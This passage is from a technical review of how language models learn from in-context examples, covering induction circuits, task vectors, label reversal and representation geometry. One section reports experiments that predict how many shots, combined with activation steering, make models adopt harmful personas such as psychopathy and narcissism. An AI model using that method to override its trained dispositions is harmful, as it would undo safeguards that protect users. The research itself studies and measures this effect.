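Later work has weakened the broader claim that in-context learning depends on induction circuits. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on the 32% of tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted. At the end of training, it was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. But it learned tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it beat the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Sahin and colleagues also cite Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), who found that removing induction heads damages in-context learning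 less than removing function-vector heads.

Copying is more likely to help with reversed labels, because the label that the examples support is already in the prompt. The ordinary model did make some use of this help. Its accuracy differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points between prompts that could contain the answer and prompts that could not, compared with 0.8 points for the altered model. So induction may contribute when reversed labels override training, even if it isn't the basis of in-context learning in general.

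### Task vectors and function vectors

In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", the model has gathered enough information by the last arrow to identify the task as giving an opposite. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced the name *task vector* for the activation at that arrow. If a researcher inserts this vector at the arrow in "big →", a prompt with no examples, the model performs the same task on the new word. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on several kinds of task with Llama-13B. Inserting a task vector raised the model's average accuracy without examples from 10% to 72%.

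A *function vector* isolates the contribution of a few heads. The procedure in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) first averages each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task. It then inserts each average into prompts whose example answers are shuffled, and measures how far this restores the right answer. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) writes the result as

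$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the largest effects and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. Adding $v_t$ to the model's activations can then make it perform the task without examples.

Both vectors are similar to a prototype, since one point replaces many examples. But for function vectors, the researcher does part of the averaging. Their success shows that a summary is enough to trigger a task, but not whether the model relies on a summary when it has the examples themselves.

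Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example formed from a weighted sum of the real ones. They derived this for a simplified transformer without the softmax function. If that single example has input $\bar x$ and answer $\bar y$, the transformer's prediction for a new input $x$ is proportional to $\bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$, which always points along $\bar y$. This rule can't handle most two-way tasks, such as changing lower case to upper case and upper case to lower. If it turned $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$, both would have to lie on the same line, so $y = ax$ and $x = ay$ for some number $a$. Then $a^2 = 1$, so $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$.

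Tests on Llama-7B with ten examples fitted this prediction. The table shows accuracy with the full examples, followed by accuracy with the task vector alone:

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to Italian | 84%, 78% | 82%, 74% | 70%, 47% |
| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |

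On the mixed letter task, the task vector usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The method did much better on copying (98%) and opposites (73%), which correspond to the two exceptions, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The full examples therefore gave the model information that the single vector had lost.

Taken literally, the theory would also rule out most one-way tasks, because different words need answers that point in different directions. But the vectors work well on one-way tasks, so a real model probably uses them partly to select a mapping already in its weights.

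### Exemplars in small transformers, rules in larger ones

The circuits show how a transformer can use its examples. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests what transformers actually do with them, using a method called *partial exposure*. Each item has two features, and only the first determines the label. The model sees AX and AW with one label, say "star", and BW with another, "circle". It then has to label BX, which it has not seen.

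A model that has learned the rule answers "circle", because the first feature is B. An exemplar model has only a slight preference for "star", because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2 and each combination in the examples appears once, the exemplar formula gives "circle" a 45% chance. A prototype model favours the rule's answer. BX differs from the "circle" prototype by one feature and from the "star" prototype by one and a half, since half of the "star" items have X. With the same factor of 0.2, "circle" has a 69% chance. A moderate preference for the rule's answer is therefore evidence against the exemplar model, but it doesn't show that the language model has learned a rule.

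Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers on artificial data. A network trained with fixed labels stored them in its weights and always followed the rule. When labels were instead assigned randomly in each training sequence, the network had to learn them from context, and it split its answers evenly between the two labels. This matches the exemplar formula only roughly. The main experiment showed BW twice to balance the labels, which should have raised the chance of "circle" to 63% under the formula. They report the same pattern without the repetition.

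They then tested language models with words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The models already preferred to generalise by colour, so the baseline was a control condition in which neither feature was more informative. A model with 1 billion parameters behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model, one with 7 billion was somewhat more rule-based, and one with 70 billion was more rule-based still. The test covered only three sizes, all of them models from 2022, but if the trend continues, override in large models should spread to questions that don't resemble the shots.

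Size alone doesn't explain the trend, because making the small transformers larger didn't produce it. Training one on sequences that required rules made it use rules in context, so Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to do this from the rule-like structure of language. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues also found that training data affect the strategy a transformer uses, in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025). On Smith and Minda's task, a transformer trained on realistic category problems again became more exemplar-based with experience, but one trained on problems generated from a hand-made formula did not.

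### Prototype and exemplar classifiers on a model's concepts

Another approach is to look for prototypes in a model's representations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then asked it for the words that matched descriptions of everyday objects. They recorded the activation just before each answer and used it as the model's representation of the object. They then used two classifiers to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food. The prototype classifier averaged the representations in each category, leaving out the object being classified, and chose the category with the nearest average. The exemplar classifier compared the object with every other object and chose the category whose members were most similar to it on average.

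On categories from THINGSplus, a set of human judgements about objects, the prototype classifier was right 90.87% of the time with 48 examples in the prompt, and the exemplar classifier 87.46%. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues had tuned the exemplar classifier's sensitivity for the best result. A more likely reason is that the categories form compact clusters, so the prototype classifier removes noise by averaging the examples.

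These results describe the geometry of the representations. The researchers ran both classifiers outside the model, which never had to categorize the objects itself. Both classifiers did well, but the model might use either method or neither. Xu and colleagues note that language models may not draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text, so the category structure could be what Lepori and colleagues call inert. The model had also learned the categories in training, so the comparison doesn't show how it forms a new category from examples in its context.

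In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues paired one description with a wrong answer, such as a random letter, and then asked about that same description. With no other examples, LLaMA3-70B repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples about other objects, it gave the right word more often. A highly sensitive exemplar model would have kept repeating the wrong answer, because the exact match was still in the prompt. The other examples seem to have outweighed that match by establishing what the task was. The smaller LLaMA3-8B recovered less well, especially when the wrong answer was a meaningless string.

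### Several strategies in one network

A transformer can learn in more than one way. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*. Each chain was a table giving, for each of ten states, the probability of every possible next state. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ chains, and the network had to predict the next state.

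One solution is an induction circuit, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. It works for any chain, including new ones. The other, which Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*, works out which training chain produced the sequence and then uses transition probabilities stored in the weights. It turns each pair of neighbouring states $s, s'$ into a vector $u(s, s')$ and averages these vectors over the sequence:

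$$\text{average} = \frac{u(s_0, s_1) + u(s_1, s_2) + \dots + u(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}.$$

Later parts of the network combine this average with the current state to make the prediction. The average functions as a task vector. When the researchers replaced the average from a chain A sequence with one from a chain B sequence, the network predicted according to chain B, even though its input still came from chain A.

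With few training chains, the networks learned to recognise them. Above about 94 chains, they first developed an induction circuit, and some later switched to recognition. Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks stop making this switch at about 7,000 chains, when they can no longer store them all. The threshold of 94 depends on which circuit develops first, and slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar division between memorising and generalising in three other training settings, and explains both as Bayesian inference with different assumptions about which tasks can occur.

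Large language models also have both kinds of component, since function-vector heads operate alongside induction heads. When the context contradicts training, recognition needs less evidence than induction, but in its memorising form it can select only patterns that the weights already contain. Induction can follow an arbitrary new pattern, but it needs more examples to estimate it. A model trained on many reversed labels might therefore reverse its answers after a few shots, yet need far more shots to learn an arbitrary reassignment of the same labels. Similarity between the shots and the question, which sets the crossover point in an exemplar model, would not explain that difference.

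## How many examples it takes to reverse a learned response

To test whether in-context examples can override a model's training, researchers usually reverse the examples' labels, because this contradicts only what the label words mean and leaves the sentences, format and possible answers the same.

### Reversed labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) compared models of many sizes on six tasks with two possible labels, such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. Each prompt held 16 examples per class, with the labels reversed. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would score 0%.

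Small models' accuracy rarely fell below 50%, the level of guessing. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed label more than three quarters of the time. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label, even though large models presumably have stronger associations to overcome.

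Instruction tuning made it harder for examples to override the labels' ordinary meanings. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. When the examples had reversed labels, its accuracy did not fall below guessing at any model size. Yet it learned better than PaLM from examples labeled with the meaningless words Foo and Bar, by 9.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but increased the model's reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

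Kossen and colleagues measured whole learning curves and dispute the claim about small models. In their tests, small models also changed their predictions when the labels were reversed. But the curves flattened before the models became as certain as they were with ordinary labels. They measured certainty by *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out. With the context window full, LLaMa-2-70B's entropy was higher with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, by 0.17 on film reviews and by 1.00 on news topics, which have four possible labels instead of two. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first but made no difference once they had enough examples.

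The same experiments included the arbitrary labels A and B, which models learned more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than reversed ones. This order makes sense if training helps the model learn ordinary labels, hinders it from learning reversed ones, and has neither effect on arbitrary ones.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) helps explain why model size matters. It separates the influence of the examples from that of the word meanings by comparing prompts with ordinary and reversed labels. The two influences favour the same answer when the labels are ordinary and opposite answers when they are reversed. Suppose the log-odds of the label that the examples support are 5 with ordinary labels and -1 with reversed ones. If the two influences add, the examples contribute 2 and the word meanings 3. Across several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, both influences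 grew with size, but the influence of the examples grew faster.

### Small models with more examples

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports an override rate of exactly zero across eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but this isn't evidence for the 2023 conclusion. The rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, so it would be zero for any model. The paper's other figures show Llama-3.1-8B moving away from its learned labels as reversed examples were added. One reversed example lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, to about chance. The experiment stopped at eight examples, so it doesn't show how accuracy would have changed with more.

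Reversed examples can even improve accuracy on the ordinary labels. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, eight reversed examples raised Llama's accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. The examples seem to have clarified the task before they had much effect on the meanings of the labels.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues tested much longer prompts in 2024, some with hundreds of examples or more. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites their work as showing that many examples can overcome biases from training, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even then. Bigelow and colleagues reused Agarwal's financial-news task with rotated labels, and Llama-3.1-8B came to favour the rotated labels within 128 examples. This was the same model as in the eight-shot experiment, though with different texts and labels, so the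 earlier failure was probably due more to the number of examples than to the size of the model.

Models without attention can also override their training. *State-space models* replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, so they can't look back at individual examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that small state-space models, and hybrids that combine them with attention, also learned reversed labels. Models with attention gained the most from additional examples, so comparing a question with each stored example may help with override.

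Model size also matters when training conflicts with an image. A model shown a picture of a peacock altered to have three legs may say that two are visible, the usual number. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 16 examples of such questions with correct answers. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 27.2 percentage points in a model with 235 billion parameters and by 15.1 in one with 32 billion, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 3 points in both. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on the altered images when judging which way an object faced.

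This override is easier than learning reversed labels because the right answer is visible in the picture, and the examples only have to show that the question is about the picture. Wang and colleagues found that examples helped little when a model lacked the visual skill.

### Identical labels

Eight examples can be enough when the new pattern is very simple. Liu asked six models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, to label short descriptions of animals as *dog* or *cat*. When all eight examples had the label *cat*, the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven *cat* labels and one *dog* label to 0% with eight *cat* labels.

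Liu takes the jump as a sign that the model commits at a threshold instead of updating smoothly. But a Bayesian reasoner who considered the rule "always answer *cat*" would also change abruptly when the last *dog* label disappeared, because a single *dog* label refutes that rule. The jump is harder to explain for a reasoner who only counts the examples for and against each label, because seven to one already strongly supports *cat*.

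In another condition, the labels were five nonsense words in varied order. The models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to *dog*. A few examples were enough to change which words the models treated as possible answers. Reversing two familiar labels takes more examples, since the model has to keep using both words but swap their meanings. The crossover point therefore depends on both the pattern in the examples and the strength of the old response.

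### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for the crossover point from Bayesian inference. It describes a language model as if it were weighing two concepts: a target $c$, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement $c'$, which covers everything else. The model's "belief" in $c$ is the probability of that concept given the context $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

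The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, $b$, which is negative if training has made the target unlikely. The second is the evidence from the context.

To calculate the evidence, they assume that every mismatched label lowers a concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. All $N$ shots in their prompts fit $c$ and none fits $c'$, so the evidence for $c$ over $c'$ should grow in proportion to $N$.

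Language models gain less than this from later shots. In earlier many-shot experiments, the negative log-likelihood of the $n$th answer approached its final level as a power law, with $A n^{-\alpha}$ still to go. Adding up these amounts over $N$ shots gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value of each further shot declines. Bigelow and colleagues use this sum as the evidence term. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the exponent, which comes from the measured curves, so the formula is partly a theory and partly an empirical fit.

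Steering adds a constant. Suppose that a linear probe can read the log-odds of $c$ from an activation vector $v$, and that its weights $w$ point along the concept direction $d$. Adding $m$ times $d$ to the activation changes the reading from $w \cdot v$ to $w \cdot v + m\,(w \cdot d)$. The increase is the same whatever $v$ was, and so whatever the context was. With $a$ for the effect of one unit of steering, the complete formula is

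$$\text{log-odds} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \sigma(\text{log-odds}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}}}.$$

One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign inside $\sigma$, which would make the target less likely with each added example. Only the sign shown here is consistent with the final formula and the measured curves.

At the crossover point, the log-odds are zero. Solving for $N$ gives

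$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Like a prototype model, the formula has no term for the similarity between the shots and the question. But its log-odds grow as a power of $N$ rather than as the logarithm of $N$, and this difference matters most in forecasts beyond the measured range.

### A worked example

Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, with no steering. The first shot adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and the 32nd adds only about 0.08. If $b = -4$, the target response starts with a probability of about 2%, and

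$$N^* = (4/0.5)^{1/0.6} = 8^{1.67} = 32.$$

If $b = -8$, then $N^* = 16^{1.67}$, or about 102. Doubling the prior log-odds more than triples the number of shots needed. A steering term of $+1$ at $b = -4$ leaves a deficit of 3, so $N^* = 6^{1.67}$, or about 20.

| Shots | Probability, $b = -4$ | Probability, $b = -4$ with steering of $+1$ | Probability, $b = -8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
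| 8 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.77 |

The same steering replaces more shots when the prior is stronger, about 12 at $b = -4$ and about 20 at $b = -8$, because later shots add less. A short test can be misleading. In the last column, the response has a probability of only 2% after 32 shots, but 70 more would raise it to 50%.

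### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally reject: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism (the "dark triad"), moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was Yes for half the statements and No for the rest, so a model could not adopt the persona just by agreeing with everything.

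The researchers tested prompts with 25 different numbers of shots, between 0 and 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences of shots, each followed by a random question, and averaged the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They repeated this at 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each model and dataset. They then fitted the four parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to each set of 725 averages.

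To test the predictions, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and compared its predictions with the omitted data. The table gives the correlations:

| Model and task | Behaviour | Crossover point $N^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
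| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already favours | 0.87 | not reported |

The formula has only four parameters for 725 averages, so overfitting is unlikely to explain these results. The larger Llama began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the 8-billion-parameter model needed many more examples to learn the rotated sentiment labels than to match the personas. Different parameter values can account for these differences, but the formula doesn't predict them, so a researcher has to measure a new model or task before calculating its crossover point.

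The parameters can also help explain why a crossover comes late. Narcissism had a later crossover than the other personas, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples and its steering vector both carry a weaker signal of the persona. A stronger prior against the persona would, on its own, delay the crossover but not weaken the steering.

### What the correlations leave open

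A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate crossover points. If every predicted $N^*$ were twice the true value, the correlation would still be 1. Long stretches where the probability is close to 0 or 1 also raise the correlations for behaviour, because many S-shaped formulas would fit them.

The omitted data came from new steering strengths. For each prediction, the formula was fitted to full curves of up to 128 shots at neighbouring strengths. The test therefore shows that the effects of steering and examples combine predictably. Because it didn't omit longer contexts, it doesn't show that the formula could predict a crossover at 100 shots from the first 20 alone.

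Averaging across contexts is another limitation, because a smooth average curve can hide sudden changes. Suppose half of the contexts switch abruptly after 10 shots and the other half after 60. Between those points, the average probability of the new response is about 0.5, although the probability in each context is close to 0 or 1. The crossover point of the average curve may therefore not apply to any particular prompt.

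Some evidence suggests that a model's answer can change suddenly within a single context. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a random process had produced a series of coin flips that in fact repeated a fixed pattern. As the series grew, the answer switched sharply from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". They interpret this as *model selection*, in which a reasoner acts on the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. The sharp switch alone doesn't establish this, because averaging can produce one too. The belief dynamics model averages over two concepts, and its curve is S-shaped because a steady rise in log-odds looks sudden when plotted as a probability.

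The steering term holds only for moderate steering strengths, and steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. In some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. These models might represent the concept in a way that a single direction can't capture, or the method might have produced poor vectors.

The formula also allows for only two concepts, which describes most text poorly. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks many concepts at once as a model reads a story, and reports that steering towards sadness also changed the reading for anger. A two-concept formula would miss this side effect because it groups anger with everything else that is not sadness.

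### Ceilings and complex patterns

In the belief dynamics model, the log-odds rise without limit, so enough consistent examples always produce override. The flattened curves that Kossen and colleagues found suggest that this is not always true. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, use a version that allows for a plateau:

$$p = p_0 + (q - p_0)\,\sigma(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}).$$

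Here $p_0$ is the floor and $q$ is the ceiling. The usual formula for $N^*$ now gives the number of examples at which the probability is halfway between them, which may not be 0.5. If the floor is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.45, the halfway point is 0.25, and in a choice between two responses the new one never becomes more likely than the old one.

They fitted this version to Llama-3.1-8B on word sequences in which each word is a neighbour of the previous one in a hidden layout, either a grid of 16 words or a ring of 16. They also let the prior depend on the layout, with $b = b_0 - \lambda C$, where $C$ is the number of bits needed to list the layout's links. The grid's 24 links take 96 bits, and the ring's 16 links take 64. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, so the model needed more text to learn the grid.

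A penalty for complexity would help explain why eight identical labels can override a word's meaning while eight reversed labels often can't. But the evidence for such a penalty is weak because it comes from only two layouts, a grid and a ring. The grid also gives most words more neighbours than the ring does, so comparing them can't show that complexity is the cause.

### When the evidence changes partway through

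The evidence term counts examples without regard to their order. Kossen and colleagues tested whether order matters by changing the labels partway through a prompt. Some prompts switched from ordinary to reversed labels, some switched from reversed to ordinary, and some alternated. After equal numbers of both kinds, the predictions still differed between prompts, favouring whichever labels had come most recently. Counting the examples of each kind would therefore give the wrong crossover point when the labelling changes within a context.

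Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) followed such a change in detail in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, they raised the curve's mean to 700. The model assigns a probability to each possible next number, so the researchers could track the mean and spread of its predicted distribution separately.

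The predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but the predicted spread first widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. During that time, the model's predictions were roughly right on average but much too uncertain. A single crossover point can't describe this, because the mean and the spread changed at different speeds.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the response of an ideal Bayesian observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one bell curve. After $n$ numbers from the new distribution, this observer's estimate of the mean is

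$$\frac{300 \times 1000 + 700\,n}{1000 + n}.$$

After 300 new numbers, the estimate is still only 392, and the predicted standard deviation is about 196. The language model adapted much faster, which shows that it wasn't pooling all the evidence equally the way Heit's formula does. This doesn't rule out Bayesian inference in general, since a Bayesian observer who allowed for sudden changes would also discount the old numbers.

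The model adapted faster still when the mean switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers. It was uncertain for less time after later switches than after the first ones, so the context affected how quickly the model responded to new evidence as well as what it predicted. In all these tests, the new numbers conflicted with earlier numbers in the same context. These tests therefore show how a model revises something it has just learned, which may be easier than overriding a disposition from training.

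Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the mean by steering. They took the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and moved the model's activations halfway along the straight line between them. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much too wide. The activations for intermediate means lie along a curve, so the straight line passes through activations that don't correspond to any of the original distributions. When they steered along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100.

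## How context rearranges the representations of words

If examples can change what a model predicts after a word, they may also change how the model represents the word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They gave familiar words places on a hidden map that had nothing to do with their meanings, and the model's representations of the words came to resemble the map. Researchers disagree about whether the model works out the map and uses it to predict the next word, or whether the resemblance is a side effect of simple copying.

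### Graph tracing

A *graph* is a set of points with links between some of them. Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as *apple*, *bird* and *sand*, at random on a four-by-four grid and linked horizontal and vertical neighbours. They took a *random walk*, moving to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and wrote down every word they passed. They gave the resulting text, such as *apple bird milk sand sun*, to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning a grid. They also tried two other graphs, a honeycomb and a ring. For the ring, the text consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

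The model has to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word is correct. Accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to those neighbours. For example, if the neighbours of *apple* are *bird* and *house*, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 after *apple*, its accuracy is 0.8. A model that spread its probability evenly over the grid's 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average.

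Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations at a given layer over the last 50 tokens of the text, then plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the text grew longer, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid, somewhat squashed at the edges. In the ring test, the early layers still reflected ordinary meaning. *Apple* and *orange* were close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the hidden layout had put them. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results. Park and colleagues compare these results with brain-imaging studies in which people saw sequences of pictures from a hidden graph and their brain activity also came to reflect the graph's structure.

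### Dirichlet energy

A plot of two dimensions out of several thousand can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit with *Dirichlet energy*. This is the sum of the squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j\ \text{linked}} \|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$. Low energy means that neighbours on the map have similar representations. (Their own formula counts each link twice, which only doubles the result.)

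For example, suppose that the hidden graph is a line, *apple – car – bird*, and that each representation is a single number:

| Arrangement | apple | car | bird | Energy | Energy as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walk | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Matches the line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| First row, shrunk | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

In the first row, the energy is $(0-3)^2 + (3-1)^2 = 13$. It falls to 2 when the words line up in the right order. It falls even further in the last row, where the words are closer together but still in the wrong order. If all three words had the same representation, the energy would be zero. Lepori and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs, linked or not. The last column shows the result. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with standardized representations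 and found the same pattern, with more noise.

Energy also explains why a plot of the representations can show the graph. Park and colleagues proved that if the representations have the lowest possible energy while staying spread out in several dimensions, their first two principal components are the coordinates mathematicians use to draw a graph on a flat surface. The measured components had cosine similarities to these coordinates of 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and the ring and about 0.75 for the honeycomb, where 1 is a perfect match.

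### A slow phase and a fast phase

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster when plotted against the logarithm of the context length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and called the bend between them the transition point. This point marks a change of slope and is different from the crossover point $N^*$. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the faster rise began, and the researchers inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

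The transition point came later on larger grids and followed a power law, so doubling the width of the grid multiplied the necessary context by a fixed factor. This makes the transition predictable from the size of the graph, but it doesn't show what mechanism causes it. A model that only copied links it had seen would also need more text for a larger grid, since a four-by-four grid has 24 links and an eight-by-eight grid has 112.

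Park and colleagues did compare the model with a simple copier. Their copier scores 1 if a word has already appeared in the context and 0 if it hasn't. With $n$ equally likely words and a context of $l$ tokens, the expected score is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

With 25 words, a copier that needs only one appearance of a word reaches 0.87 after only 50 tokens. A second version needed two appearances. Neither curve had the model's slow and fast phases. But these results rule out only a copier that is perfect from the first or second example. In a real model, copying competes with everything training has taught it about what follows *apple*, so copying may need many examples to outweigh that training.

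Park and colleagues suggest *percolation* as a possible reason for the sudden bend. If links appear one at a time between random points, they first form many small clusters, which then suddenly join into one large cluster. While the clusters are separate, a model can reach zero energy by giving all the words in each cluster the same representation, which carries no information about the layout. They call the analogy loose because their graphs were small. It also suits the ring better than the grid, because the grid's links came from a continuous walk. Each new link in such a walk starts from the word where the last one ended, so the links seen so far always form a single cluster.

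### The weekday test

Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week already have strong connections with each other, and earlier work had found that models arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order, so that Monday might be between Wednesday and Saturday, and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from the new ring.

At first the model predicted days that were neighbours in the usual order. This tendency dropped very quickly, then faded slowly as the model began to follow the new order. By the end, the context had overridden the trained response, but the first two principal components of the representations still showed the usual order. A ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth components, and the energy for that ring fell only there.

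These findings are consistent because a direction along which the activations vary little can still strongly affect the output. The context seems to have added a new structure beside the old one, and later layers used the new one to predict the next day.

The trained structure may also be more complex than a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it using 32,799 excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. It swaps in each of the seven days while keeping the preceding text the same, which separates movement around the ring from shifts that the surrounding text causes. Averages alone can't separate the two, because seven averages in the right order around a centre would look like a ring in either case.

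The trained order doesn't always remain dominant. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models an explicit rule for a new order, whereas Park and colleagues had given them only examples. In capable Gemma and Qwen models, the representations had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.9 to the new structure and near zero to the trained one. When David and Fomin replaced the activation for one item with that for another, the model named the item that came after the substitute in the new order, so it was using this information when it answered. A stated rule may therefore reorganise representations more thoroughly than examples do, but the two studies also used different models and measures, so the rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

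### The case for induction circuits

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid. An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current word and copies the word that came next, so it always predicts a valid step without needing a map of the grid.

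Arditi repeated the grid experiment on the same model, which reached an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. He scored all 1,024 of its attention heads on repeated random text to find the strongest induction heads and previous-token heads, the two parts of an induction circuit. Then he *ablated* some of them, which means setting their output to zero:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid in the word averages |
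|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 others, chosen at random | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Clear |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Lost |

Without the 32 induction heads, the model still had a clear grid in its representations but predicted badly, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. The last row is harder to interpret because ablating the previous-token heads damaged both the predictions and the grid. To show that the model doesn't need the grid, an experiment would have to remove the grid and leave accuracy high.

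Arditi also explains how a grid could arise without any map. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector, and in a random walk that preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

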